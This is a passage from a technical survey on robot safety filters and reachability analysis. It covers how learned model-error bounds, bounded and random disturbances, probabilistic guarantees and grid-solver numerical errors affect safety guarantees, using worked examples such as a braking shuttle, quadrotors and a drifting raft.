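At states where $V$ exceeds $\alpha$, the error may be larger than assumed and $V$ may fall, but only as far as $\alpha$. Step 2 assumes that $V$ has a gradient at every state on the surface. Fisac and colleagues show that $V$ has a gradient at almost every state, so a surface with kinks needs a more careful argument.

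Suppose the shuttle's track has an unexpected ramp in the last metre before the wall, where no shuttle has taken measurements. The surface $V = 0$ reaches the wall, so it passes through states where the bound is wrong. Because $V$ never exceeds the distance to the wall, the surface $V = 1$ m stays at least 1 m from the wall and avoids those states. A filter that switches at 1 m therefore keeps its guarantee, and the shuttle never drives onto the ramp.

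The theorem makes the engineers' task easier because the bound needs to hold on only one of the infinitely many surfaces between zero and the machine's present value. It does not, however, identify a suitable surface.

### Checking the bound during operation

Solving the game again can take seconds or minutes, and meanwhile the machine may enter a region where the bound is wrong. Akametalu and colleagues therefore compare each new residual with the interval for the current state. With a single error component, their measure of reliability is

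$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{|\hat{d} - \bar{d}(x)|}{m\,\sigma(x)},$$

where $m$ is the number of standard deviations in the interval. It equals 1 at the centre of the interval, 0 at the edge and less than 0 outside. When $\lambda$ falls to a threshold, 0.1 in their main flight test, the filter raises its switching level from zero to the present value of $V$. From then on it applies the safe control at or below that level. The theorem guarantees safety if the bound is still correct on at least one surface between zero and the new level.

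Sensor noise can trigger this rule unnecessarily. In the shuttle example with two measurements, about one reading in twelve at 10 m would fall below the threshold because of noise alone. Fisac and colleagues instead update the Gaussian process, which allows for noise, with the new residuals and compute the probability that the true error at the current state lies in the old interval. The safe control takes over if this probability falls below a threshold.

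That check covers only the current state. They also derive a stronger one, the probability that the bound holds throughout at least one surface between zero and the present value, which is a lower limit on the probability of remaining safe for all time. But computing it requires joint probabilities over many states, and the numerical methods they cite could handle only about 25 points at once. Their flights used the local check.

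In an early flight test, Akametalu and colleagues deliberately gave a quadrotor a bound a tenth of the one they had used before. The quadrotor hit the ground twice without the check, but when the check was on, it climbed to the state it had computed to be safest and stayed there until it had a new model. This response is restrictive, but the model was wrong everywhere in this test.

Fisac and colleagues report a less artificial failure. They started with a bound of ±1.5 m/s² at all states, then fitted a Gaussian process to the quadrotor's first 10 seconds of flight. The new bound was too narrow, which made the safe set too large. Soon afterwards, the residuals approached the edge of the new bound, and the filter kept the quadrotor away from the ground. A third safe set, computed from 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and the check did not intervene again.

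Their last experiment used a lighter quadrotor that followed a slow up-and-down path, with a bound of ±2 m/s² that amply covered its ordinary model error. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the ground. The quadrotor used part of its motor power to hold its position against the air, which affected its vertical motion. It struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but when the check was on, the filter detected the discrepancy and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

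The fan is a disturbance, because someone can switch it on or off between two otherwise identical runs. But while it runs, its push at a given height is much the same each time, so the residuals look like model error that depends on height. The check reacts to the size of the discrepancy without identifying its cause. That was enough here, because retreating was right either way. The cause would matter if engineers refitted $d(x)$, since a bound learned with the fan on would be wrong once it was off. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less.

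The experiment shows that a local check can prevent a crash when the fault is confined to a region the machine can avoid. The quadrotor could not have retreated from a gust that filled the room.

### Errors that depend on the control

With worn brakes, the model error is $0.1u$, so two stops with different braking commands $u$ give different residuals at the same distance and speed. A Gaussian process that takes only the state as input must treat the difference as noise. If all the data came from gentle stops at 2 m/s², the Gaussian process would estimate the error at about 0.2 m/s². Its bound would then fail under full braking, the control that keeps the shuttle safe, because the true loss there is more than twice as large.

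The model's error also depends on the control input when motors produce less torque than commanded. An unknown load causes the same problem, because an error in the mass changes the effect of every force. Shih, Meier and Rai point out in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that robot arms easily violate the assumption that the error is independent of the control input.

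Wang and colleagues include the control explicitly. They assume that the law of motion is *control-affine*, meaning that it is a straight-line function of the control at each state, and they give the model two error terms:

$$\dot{x} = \bar{f}_1(x) + d_1(x) + \big(\bar{f}_2(x) + d_2(x)\big)u$$

The term $d_1$ is an error in the motion without control, such as one caused by the shuttle's slope. The term $d_2$ is an error in the *gain*, the effect of each unit of control, such as one caused by the worn brakes. The total error is $d_1(x) + d_2(x)u$.

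The model averages the outputs of an ensemble of five neural networks trained on the same task. The bound on each error term is three times the standard deviation of the networks' outputs. If the networks estimate the brake gain as 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.014. The bounds on the gain are therefore about 0.86 and 0.94, and the analysis assumes a deceleration of at least 4.3 m/s² at full braking.

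The gain error makes the game harder to solve, because the worst value of $d_2$ depends on the direction of the control. Wang and colleagues find an exact formula for the case in which each error and each control has its own interval containing zero. With one control and symmetric error intervals, it takes a simple form. Let $s = \nabla V \cdot \bar{f}_2$ be the rate at which one unit of control raises the value according to the model, and let $m = \sum_i |\partial V/\partial x_i|\,\delta_i$ be the most by which the gain error can change that rate, where $\delta_i$ is the bound on component $i$ of $d_2$. The safe control is

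$$u^* = \begin{cases} u_{\max} & \text{if } s > m,\\ u_{\min} & \text{if } s < -m,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The third case applies where the control might do the opposite of what the model predicts. If the networks disagreed so much that the brake gain could lie anywhere from −0.2 to 2.0, pressing the brake might speed the shuttle up, so the formula would give zero braking. The remaining error $d_1$ takes whichever end of its interval lowers the value.

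The experimenters tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within $0.6\pi$ radians (108°) of upright for 0.7 seconds. The networks had 300 training samples. Because the experimenters knew the true law of motion, they could compute the true safe set for comparison.

| Treatment of model error | Computed safe set |
|---|---|
| None: the average of the networks | Partly outside the true safe set |
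| Ensemble bound that depends on state and control | Entirely inside the true safe set |
| Ensemble bound that depends on state only | Smaller than with the control-dependent bound |
| One bound for all states, from conformal prediction | Empty |

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out examples to compute a bound that holds with a chosen probability, here 95%. Wang and colleagues had 5,000 such examples, but the safe set was still empty. They attribute this to using the same bound at every state, which meant it had to be large enough for the worst errors.

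The state-only version replaces $d_2 u$ with an error large enough to cover the strongest control. When the control can push equally hard in both directions and $|s|$ exceeds $m$, the two versions give the same Hamiltonian, because the safe control is already at full strength. The control-dependent version is less conservative where the effect of the control is in doubt, since setting the control to zero removes the gain error. It is also less conservative when the control can push harder in one direction than the other. With a lorry close behind, for example, a car may be safest coasting, but a state-only analysis would still allow for an error of 0.5 m/s² from brakes that the driver is not using.

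Wang and colleagues also used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which carried a load and had to stay inside a rectangle while moving forward at constant speed. They trained five networks on 120 runs of about 5 seconds, or roughly 12,000 samples. The robot left the rectangle when it started from either of two states that the average model classed as safe and used the corresponding controller. It stayed inside when it started from either of two nearby states in the safe set computed with the ensemble bound. Because the starting points differed, the experiment is mainly a test of the two safe sets.

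In another trial, the robot started from the same state with each filter. One filter used a standard three-variable vehicle model that ignored the load and had no error bound, and the robot left the rectangle. The filter based on the ensemble turned the robot earlier and kept it inside. These are only a few runs of one robot, but both failures occurred in states that an analysis without an error bound had classed as safe.

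Another approach describes the error through physical quantities such as mass and inertia. Shih and colleagues train a safety controller in simulation that takes these quantities as inputs. During operation, the robot estimates them from its own motion, simulates the controller for a range of plausible values, and uses the results to judge whether its present state is safe. The method handles control-dependent error and works in simulation for a quadrotor with eight state variables, too many for a grid. But it covers only errors that a change in those quantities can reproduce. For example, it would not represent a joint that sticks unless friction were one of the quantities.

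### How a fitted bound can fail

The Gaussian process interval is reliable only if the kernel is suitable. Suppose the shuttle has measured 0.5 m/s² at 6 m and 10 m, but there is an unmeasured 10% ramp between them, where the true loss is about 1.0 m/s². With a length $\ell$ of 4 m, the interval at 8 m is 0.30 to 0.77 m/s², and the true error is about four standard deviations from the prediction. With a length of 1 m, the interval is −0.85 to 1.11 m/s² and contains the true error. The two measurements are identical, so they give no reason to prefer the shorter length. The engineers need to know beforehand how abruptly the slope can change, or to take a measurement on the ramp.

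A surprising residual does not necessarily widen the interval, because the formula for $\sigma^2(x_*)$ uses the states of the measurements but not the residuals. While the kernel's constants stay fixed, a large residual shifts the prediction but leaves the standard deviation the same as a small one would. In the method of Fisac and colleagues, the constants stay fixed between updates and change only when the engineers refit them.

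An ensemble's bound measures how much its networks disagree, so it misses any mistake that they share. Suppose the brakes deliver exactly what the driver commands up to 4 m/s², but at 5 m/s² the wheels lock and the car decelerates at only 4 m/s². A control-affine network cannot represent this bend. With plenty of data at commands of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m/s², every network would approach the same best straight line, which gives 4.5 m/s² at full braking. The networks would agree almost perfectly and still overestimate the braking by 0.5 m/s², and adding more networks of the same form would not help. From 10 m/s, the analysis would allow 11.2 m for a stop that takes 12.5 m. Wang and colleagues call their measure of uncertainty heuristic and concede that the bounds may not reflect the actual errors. Their pendulum result shows that the safe set was right in one case, but it could have been right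 even if the bound failed at some states.

Both methods are also less reliable far from the data. There, the Gaussian process interval returns to its starting width, which $\sigma_f$ sets and which is ±1.0 m/s² in the shuttle example. If the engineers fit $\sigma_f$ to data from states where the model is accurate, the interval will be narrow everywhere, including at states the machine has never visited. The quadrotor's second safe set, which rested on only 10 seconds of flight, shows how a bound from little data can be too narrow. The networks in an ensemble don't necessarily disagree more as the distance from the data grows.

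A limit on how fast the law of motion can change gives a firmer bound. Ornik (2019), in *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, assumes that the dynamics are known exactly at one state, and that $f_1$ and $f_2$ change by at most $L_1$ and $L_2$ per unit of distance. At distance $r$ from the known state, the error of a model that keeps the known values is then at most

$$L_1 r + L_2 r\,|u|.$$

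Suppose the shuttle's slope error is exactly 0.5 m/s² at 6 m and changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre. At 10 m, it must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 m/s², and at 18 m between −0.7 and 1.7 m/s². Unlike the Gaussian process interval, this one keeps widening. It is guaranteed to contain the error if the assumed rate is correct, but the rate has to come from outside the data, for example from road-building standards. A sudden ramp would violate this assumption too.

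Ornik uses the limit for a different purpose, to find airports that a damaged aircraft can certainly reach. This requires the set of states that the aircraft can reach under every law of motion consistent with what the pilot knows. To ensure that a machine avoids failure, an analyst instead needs the set of states that it could reach under at least one such law. As knowledge gets poorer, the first set shrinks and the second grows.

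### What a wider bound costs

Engineers could guard against these failures by widening every bound, but the safety filter would then intervene more often. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in simulations of the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale race car. At each control step, the filter computed where the car could go over a short horizon. If this reachable set touched an obstacle or a wall, a slower collision-avoiding controller took over. The experimenters set the width of the parameter intervals by hand, so the study measures the effect of uncertainty but doesn't test whether a fitted bound is correct.

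The table gives the median area of the reachable set and the share of the time that a neural network steering from camera images kept control. One set of runs used the car's exact position, and the other used an estimate computed from sensor readings by a particle filter, an algorithm that tracks many possible positions at once.

| Parameter uncertainty | Area, exact position | Network in control | Area, estimated position | Network in control |
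|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.90 | 80% | 10.15 | 77% |
| 15% | 10.56 | 76% | 20.30 | 65% |
| 30% | 24.05 | 45% | 34.44 | 42% |
| 45% | 47.71 | 38% | 2443.18 | 2% |

The areas are sums over overlapping boxes, so only their relative sizes matter. With the exact position, the area grows about 16-fold. This growth is closer to quadratic, as one would expect if the length and width of each box both grow in proportion to the uncertainty. Musau and colleagues call it exponential, but exponential growth would multiply the area by the same factor for every five points of uncertainty, whereas the first five multiply it by 1.68 and the last five by only 1.21.

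The network's time in control falls unevenly as uncertainty grows. At 15% uncertainty, the reachable set is more than three times as large as at zero, but the network still drives for almost as much of the time, presumably because the larger set usually still fits on the track. Between 15% and 30%, its share of the time falls by 31 percentage points. With an estimated position, the reachable set's area rises steadily to 40.47 at 35% uncertainty, then jumps to 591.92 at 40%, where the network is in control 18% of the time.

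## Environmental disturbances as bounded sets and as random noise

More data can narrow the bound on a model's error, but the wind will still differ from one run to the next. Engineers describe such a disturbance in one of two ways. The bounded description is that of the safety game, in which an opponent who can see the control picks any value in the set $\mathcal{D}$ at every instant. In the random description, the values follow a probability distribution, and the guarantee is a probability:

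$$\Pr\big(x(t) \notin \mathcal{F}\ \text{ for all } t \le T\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the engineers accept for the whole run.

The same wind can give very different results under the two descriptions. Suppose a puck starts at rest on frictionless ice, and a coin toss every 0.1 seconds decides whether the wind accelerates it forwards or backwards at 0.1 m/s². In the bounded analysis, the worst case is that the wind pushes forwards all 100 times in 10 seconds, which moves the puck 5 m. In the random analysis, most of the pushes cancel. The displacement has a standard deviation of about 0.6 m, and the puck ends up within 2 m of its starting point in more than 999 runs out of 1,000.

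### What each description costs

The bounded description needs a limit that the disturbance never exceeds. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) gives two reasons why this suits random disturbances badly. First, many random disturbances have no limit. If gusts follow a Gaussian distribution, for example, they can have any strength, so no bounded set contains them all. Second, where a limit does exist, the analysis guards against behaviour that almost never occurs. In the puck example, the coin comes up forwards 100 times in a row with a probability of about $10^{-30}$, yet that one sequence determines the worst-case figure of 5 m.

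Modelling a disturbance as random noise requires more knowledge than bounding it. Engineers must know how often each value occurs and how values at different times depend on each other, and they must accept some chance of failure. They must also redefine the unsafe region. The 2026 doctoral thesis *Safe operation region estimation and certification* treats the bounded case as a game and defines separate sets for the random case. One contains the states from which the system enters the failure set with high probability, whatever the controller does.

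Only the bounded description covers an attacker who chooses the disturbance. A 99.9% guarantee means that dangerous sequences are rare when chance produces them, but an attacker can pick one every time. An attacker who controlled the wind could move the puck 5 m on every run. The bounded guarantee holds against an attacker as long as every push stays within $\mathcal{D}$, but a set based on ordinary weather may be too small if the attacker has a powerful fan.

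One analysis can include both kinds of disturbance. Liu and colleagues add a random term to the law of motion. If nothing depends directly on time, the change in the state over a very short interval is

$$\mathrm{d}x = f(x,d)\,\mathrm{d}t + g(x)\,\mathrm{d}W.$$

The disturbance $d$ is bounded, but its statistics are unknown. $W$ is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk as its steps become smaller and more frequent, and $g$ sets the strength of this noise. The guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ for every signal $d$ that stays within its bounds. Engineers can therefore include anything an attacker might influence in $d$ and model turbulence with $W$.

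### Correlation over time

The puck stays close to its starting point because the wind picks a new direction ten times a second. Real wind can blow the same way for minutes. Suppose that each push still has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$ m/s², but that the wind changes only every $\Delta$ seconds. If $\Delta$ is much shorter than the run time $T$, the standard deviation of the displacement is about

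$$\sigma\sqrt{\Delta\, T^3/3}.$$

| Time between changes | Standard deviation of displacement after 10 s |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.18 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.58 m |
| 1 s | 1.8 m |
| 10 s (constant push) | 5.0 m |

A single reading of the wind has the same distribution in every row. An engineer who assumed that the wind's direction was redrawn at random every 0.1 seconds would consider a displacement of 5 m almost impossible, at nearly nine standard deviations. If the direction were drawn once and then stayed fixed, the puck would move 5 m on every run.

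The first row also shows that a simulation will understate the effect of the noise if the programmer shortens the time step but leaves $\sigma$ unchanged. With a fine enough step, the noise has almost no effect. To preserve the effect, $\sigma$ must grow in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$.

The bounded description needs no information about how the disturbance is correlated over time, because the allowed sequences already include a constant push. The drawback is that the analysis allows for a constant push even where the wind fluctuates.

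Fiacchini and Alamo (2020), in *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance*, call the usual assumption of independence "often unrealistic" and offer a compromise for linear systems $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + w_k$. They do not need the distribution of $w_k$. They need an upper bound on its variance and another on how strongly its values at two different times can be correlated. The correlation may fade as the times move apart, or it may persist, as it does for a constant push. From these bounds they compute a matrix $\Gamma_w$, which is larger than the variance alone to allow for the correlation. They then follow the spread of the state from step to step, starting at zero:

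$$\Gamma_{k+1} = A\,\Gamma_k A^{\top} + \Gamma_w$$

At any step $k$, a state with $n$ variables satisfies $x_k^{\top}\Gamma_k^{-1}x_k \le r$ with probability at least $1 - n/r$.

Suppose a controller removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, so that $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + w_k$, where the disturbance $w_k$ has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The standard deviation of $x_k$ settles at 2.3 cm if the values of $w_k$ are independent, and at 10 cm if $w_k$ keeps the same random value at every step. Fiacchini and Alamo's main formula gives exactly 10 cm for the constant disturbance, but 5.3 cm for independent values, more than twice the true figure.

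Because the method does not use the distribution, its sets have to be larger. For two state variables and a 99% target, $r$ is 200, so the set extends about 14 standard deviations in each direction, while about 3 would be enough if the distribution were Gaussian. The method also requires a system that settles down by itself, which the puck does not. Its probability applies to each step separately, so it does not give the probability that the system stays in the sets for a whole run.

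### From one step to a whole run

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of failure at each of 50 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of a run without failure is $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%. The *union bound*, also known as Boole's inequality, holds whether or not the steps are independent. It states that the probability of at least one event is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of all the events, so the chance of a run without failure is at least $1 - 50 \times 0.01 = 50\%$.

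The true figure depends on how failures at different steps are correlated. It is 50% if no run can fail at more than one step. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) associates adding the probabilities with mutually exclusive failures, and multiplying them with independent ones. At the other extreme, a constant push might be too strong on 1% of runs and cause a failure at every step of those runs, so the robot would complete 99% of its runs safely.

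In that last case, checking more often makes both calculations worse. With 500 steps, multiplication gives a 0.7% chance of a safe run and the union bound guarantees nothing, although the robot still completes 99% of its runs. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling [with Appendices]* (2020) warns that such estimates are highly sensitive to the time step. With too few steps, the calculations can miss a robot clipping a corner between two of them. For this reason, *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) concludes that either calculation may underestimate the risk.

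Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, found that these approximations can be wrong by large multiples even in simple examples. They instead simulate whole runs and count the collisions, which accounts for any correlation in the model. With $m$ runs and a collision probability $p$, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{mp}$, so estimating a 1% risk to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 runs. To reduce that number, they draw noise that causes collisions more often and give each of those runs less weight. The result is an estimate rather than a guarantee, and its accuracy depends on the assumed distribution.

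Liu and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the whole run without summing over steps. They compare the noisy trajectory with the one the system would follow under the same bounded disturbance $d$ without noise, and compute a distance $r$ such that the probability of the two ever being more than $r$ apart is at most $\delta$. Engineers then remove a strip of width $r$ from the edge of the permitted region and use a method for bounded disturbances to check whether the noise-free system stays in what remains. If it does, the noisy system stays in the original region with probability at least $1-\delta$.

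To find $r$, they use a function that increases with the separation and whose expected value grows no faster than a known rate. An inequality due to the mathematician Joseph Doob then limits the probability that this function exceeds a given level at any time during the run. For a system that neither amplifies nor damps deviations, the result is

$$r = \sigma\sqrt{T\big(\varepsilon_1 n + \varepsilon_2 \log(1/\delta)\big)}, \qquad \varepsilon_1 = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon^2}, \quad \varepsilon_2 = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

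where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $n$ is the number of state variables and the analyst may choose any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Their bound for the final moment alone has the same formula, so covering all the earlier moments costs nothing extra.

With one state variable, $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ equal to 1 m and $\delta$ equal to 0.1%, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives an $r$ of 4.2 m. The union bound gives 5.7 m for 1,000 checks and 6.1 m for 10,000. It grows without limit as the checks become more frequent, so it cannot cover continuous time.

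The formula gives an unnecessarily loose bound for long runs of a system that steers back towards its planned path. Liu and colleagues divide such runs into short intervals and combine them with the union bound. When deviations decay at a rate of 0.5 over 10 units of time, this reduces a factor in the bound from 148 to about 3.3.

### Learning the disturbance with probabilistic zonotopes

All these methods assume that someone has already supplied the limits or the distribution. Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, start with deliberately loose ones and tighten them with data. A probabilistic zonotope is an ordinary zonotope with a Gaussian part added:

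$$\mathcal{Z} = \big\{\, c + G_d\,\alpha + G_s\,\nu \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1,\;\; \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) \,\big\}$$

The columns of $G_d$ are the bounded generators and those of $G_s$ are the random ones. Since the Gaussian part is unbounded, the method cuts off each component of $\nu$ at a fixed number of standard deviations, chosen so that the whole vector falls within the cutoffs with probability $1-\delta$. For two components and $\delta = 0.001$, the cutoff is about 3.5 standard deviations.

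The method applies to linear systems $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$ with unknown matrices $A$ and $B$. It requires a recording of states and controls varied enough to identify the matrices, a loose initial range for the matrices and a loose initial set for the disturbance. Modares and colleagues treat future disturbances as random, but treat those that acted during the recording as fixed, unmeasured values that the data can narrow down.

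The braking vehicle is a simple case with only bounded terms. Let the measured deceleration be $bu + w$, where the brake gain $b$ lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and the disturbance $w$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². In two stops with $u = 5$ m/s², the vehicle decelerates at 4.3 and 4.8 m/s².

1. The range for the gain limits each past disturbance. In the first stop, $w = 4.3 - 5b$ lies between −0.7 and 0.3, and the initial set cuts this to between −0.5 and 0.3. In the second stop, $w$ lies between −0.2 and 0.5.
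2. The same gain must explain both stops. The first allows gains from 0.80 to 0.96 and the second from 0.86 to 1.00, so the gain lies between 0.86 and 0.96. This in turn narrows the first disturbance to between −0.5 and 0, and the second to between 0 and 0.5.
3. The new range for the gain, half as wide as before, replaces the old one.
4. A linear program finds the smallest shifted and scaled copy of the initial disturbance set that contains every estimate and stays inside the initial set. In this case it is still −0.5 to 0.5.
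5. The reachability calculation uses the new ranges, and the next batch of data refines them again.

The model improves here although the disturbance set does not shrink. Modares and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with two state variables, where they compared the areas of the reachable sets after four steps.

| Calculation | Area |
|---|---|
| True matrices known | 15.6 |
| Refined model and disturbance, probabilistic | 115.2 |
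| Refined disturbance, worst-case bounds | 142.4 |
| Original disturbance, worst-case bounds | 151.6 |
| No refinement | 255.5 |

Refinement reduces the area by 55%, and Modares and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the better model. The two worst-case rows support this, since refining the disturbance alone reduces the area by only 6%. The refined set is still about seven times as large as the one with known matrices. Computing it takes about 1.8 seconds per step, compared with 3 to 18 milliseconds for simpler zonotope methods.

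The guarantee uses the union bound. The reachable sets contain the true ones for $k$ steps with probability at least

$$1 - (k+1)\,\delta,$$

which allows for one failure of the model set and one for each disturbance. With $\delta = 0.001$, this is 99.5% for 4 steps and 94.9% for 50, and it reaches zero at 999.

Treating the cut-off as a hard limit does not prevent this accumulation. In one comparison, the noise had a 0.037% chance of exceeding such a limit at each step, which gives a 4% chance of at least one violation over 100 independent steps and a 31% chance over 1,000. When Modares and colleagues widened the limit until violations practically disappeared, the reachable sets became two to three times as large.

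The guarantee is weakest at step 4. The learned set contains the past disturbances, but the guarantee depends on whether it also contains the next one. Modares and colleagues rely on a theorem that treats the estimates as independent samples, but they note elsewhere in the paper that the estimates are coupled. In the brake example, both estimates depend on the same unknown gain. The theorem also requires about 11,200 estimates for a disturbance with two components and a level of 0.001, and the method keeps the original disturbance set until it has enough. The simulation updates its sets every 20 steps, so this would take about 560 updates.

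They also tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car, fitting the sets to 261 samples from three runs and checking them on a separate run. For targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, the measured state fell inside the predicted set 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% of the time. The paper reports that the guarantee was met, but 98.2% is below the 99% target. That figure is consistent with one miss in about 55 test points, too few to check a 99% target.

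Sets fitted to only one run were too optimistic and did not generalize to other runs. A disturbance that differs between runs but hardly changes within one, like the slope of a hill, would have this effect.

### Changed conditions and monitoring

These guarantees no longer hold if the disturbance leaves the assumed set or distribution. Suppose the braking vehicle's filter assumes a slope that reduces deceleration by up to 0.5 m/s², but the actual slope reduces it by 0.8 m/s². From 10 m/s, the filter starts to brake 11.1 m from the wall. The vehicle needs 11.9 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 2.6 m/s.

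A moderate change in the noise distribution can greatly reduce the chance that a disturbance stays within a limit over many steps. Gaussian noise has a 99.7% chance of staying within three standard deviations at each step, and an 87% chance of doing so for 50 independent steps. If its standard deviation doubles and the limit stays the same, those chances fall to 87% and less than 0.1%. A gust above the limit may not necessarily cause a crash, but a guarantee that relies on the limit no longer applies.

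Monitoring can reveal some of these changes. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2024) uses a moving horizon estimator, which repeatedly estimates the disturbance from the most recent measurements. A reachability calculation then uses the estimate to check, in real time, that the system avoids dangerous states.

A single reading outside a bounded set shows that the set is wrong, unless sensor noise could explain the reading. The controller can then retreat, as the quadrotor did from the fan. A change in correlation is harder to detect because each reading may look normal. If the puck's wind begins to blow steadily forwards, every reading is still 0.1 m/s², and only the sequence is unusual.

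An alarm that sounds after ten pushes in the same direction would respond within 1 second, after the puck has moved 5 cm. But coin tosses would also set it off about once every 100 seconds, by producing ten in a row. If the alarm waits for 20 in a row, false alarms occur only about once every 29 hours, but the puck moves 20 cm before the alarm sounds.

The safety margin has to cover the effect of a change during the time needed to detect it and respond. An attacker can make detection useless by keeping every reading normal until the machine has no room left to recover, and then pushing hard. Only a disturbance set that already includes that push protects against this attack.

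## Numerical error in grid and set-based calculations

Even with a correct model and disturbance set, a computer only approximates the value function or the reachable set. A grid solver can err in either direction, so it may label an unsafe state safe. Set propagation errs only by making the reachable set too large, provided that rounding error does not invalidate the result.

### How a grid solver makes mistakes

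A grid solver stores the value at regularly spaced states, called nodes, and works backwards from the end of the horizon in short time steps. At each node it estimates the gradient from differences between neighbouring values (finite differences) and uses the Hamiltonian to update the value. It then caps the value at $\ell$, as the variational inequality requires.

Suppose a raft without an engine drifts to the right at 1 m/s towards a post at $x = 0$. Failure means coming within 0.2 m of the post's centre, so $\ell(x) = |x| - 0.2$. The raft's future depends on the states to its right, so the solver compares each node with its right-hand neighbour. *Upwinding* is this practice of taking differences on the side from which the information comes. With drift speed $c$, node spacing $\Delta x$ and time step $\Delta t$, the update is

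$$V_i \leftarrow \min\Big\{\ell_i,\; V_i + \frac{c\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}\,(V_{i+1} - V_i)\Big\}.$$

If the nodes are 1 m apart and each step lasts half a second, the update averages a node's value with its neighbour's. At the node 1 m to the left of the post, it gives these results:

| Time remaining | Computed value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 s | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 s | 0.05 | −0.20 |

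In the last row, the raft drifts into the post, but the solver labels its starting point safe. The error comes from a kink in the exact value. With half a second remaining, this value falls from 0.3 at $x = -1$ to −0.2 at $x = -0.5$, then stays flat as far as the post. The solver stores values only at $x = -1$ and at the post, and interpolates linearly between them, which gives 0.05 in the middle.

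A time step of one second would give the exact answer here, because the raft would move exactly one node per step. In most systems the speed varies from state to state, so no single step fits every node. The calculation can become unstable if the step is long enough for the state to move past the neighbouring node. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) limits the time step so that the fastest motion covers at most three quarters of the grid spacing per step.

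The direction of motion often depends on the control and the disturbance, which makes it hard to say which side is upwind. The Lax-Friedrichs method uses both sides. If $p^-$ and $p^+$ are the slopes to the left and right of a node, it replaces the Hamiltonian $H$ by

$$H\Big(\frac{p^- + p^+}{2}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(p^+ - p^-),$$

where $\alpha$ is at least the greatest speed. For the raft, with $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as upwinding. The second term is artificial dissipation, or numerical viscosity. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Viability Analysis of Constrained Waste-to-Energy Systems under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2025) relies on it to keep the solution stable, but it also blurs the value function, lowering peaks and filling in valleys. Around a narrow obstacle the value function is a valley, so filling it in makes the obstacle look less dangerous.

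Blurring has the opposite effect on the braking vehicle, whose value $p - v^2/(2a)$ curves downwards as speed increases. With speeds spaced $h$ apart, upwinding computes the stopping distance $S$ from the one at the next lower speed:

$$S(v) = S(v-h) + \frac{h\,v}{a}$$

From 10 m/s, this gives 11 m when $h$ is 1 m/s, whereas the exact value is 10 m. The same scheme is therefore too conservative for the vehicle and too optimistic for the raft.

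Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, note that grid solvers generally guarantee neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of the unsafe region. An under-approximation is dangerous because it leaves out unsafe states, as happened in the pursuit game of Vertovec and colleagues, where the computed value had the wrong sign.

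More elaborate schemes reduce the error where the value function is smooth. Weekly and Bayen use WENO5, which estimates each slope from several neighbouring nodes and gives less weight to combinations that cross a kink. In smooth regions, halving the grid spacing can reduce WENO5's error about 32-fold. But Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that kinks still cause inaccuracies in such schemes, and that it is hard to predict how fine a grid needs to be. Kinks are common in safety problems because the value function usually has one where the best choice changes. For example, a robot heading straight for an obstacle may do equally well by steering left or right.

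### Estimating the error by refinement

Engineers can estimate the error by solving the problem again on a finer grid. Suppose a first-order scheme, whose error is roughly proportional to the grid spacing, gives a value of 0.42 at some state and 0.36 with half the spacing. If the error has also halved, the remaining error equals the change of 0.06, which suggests a limit of 0.30. For the braking vehicle, halving the spacing reduces the computed stopping distance from 11 m to 10.5 m. The same reasoning gives 10 m, which is exact because the error in this example is exactly proportional to the spacing.

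The figure of 0.30 is only an estimate, because two results do not show how quickly the error is shrinking. If the error is proportional to the spacing raised to the power $q$, the estimated limit is

$$V_{\text{fine}} - \frac{V_{\text{coarse}} - V_{\text{fine}}}{2^q - 1}.$$

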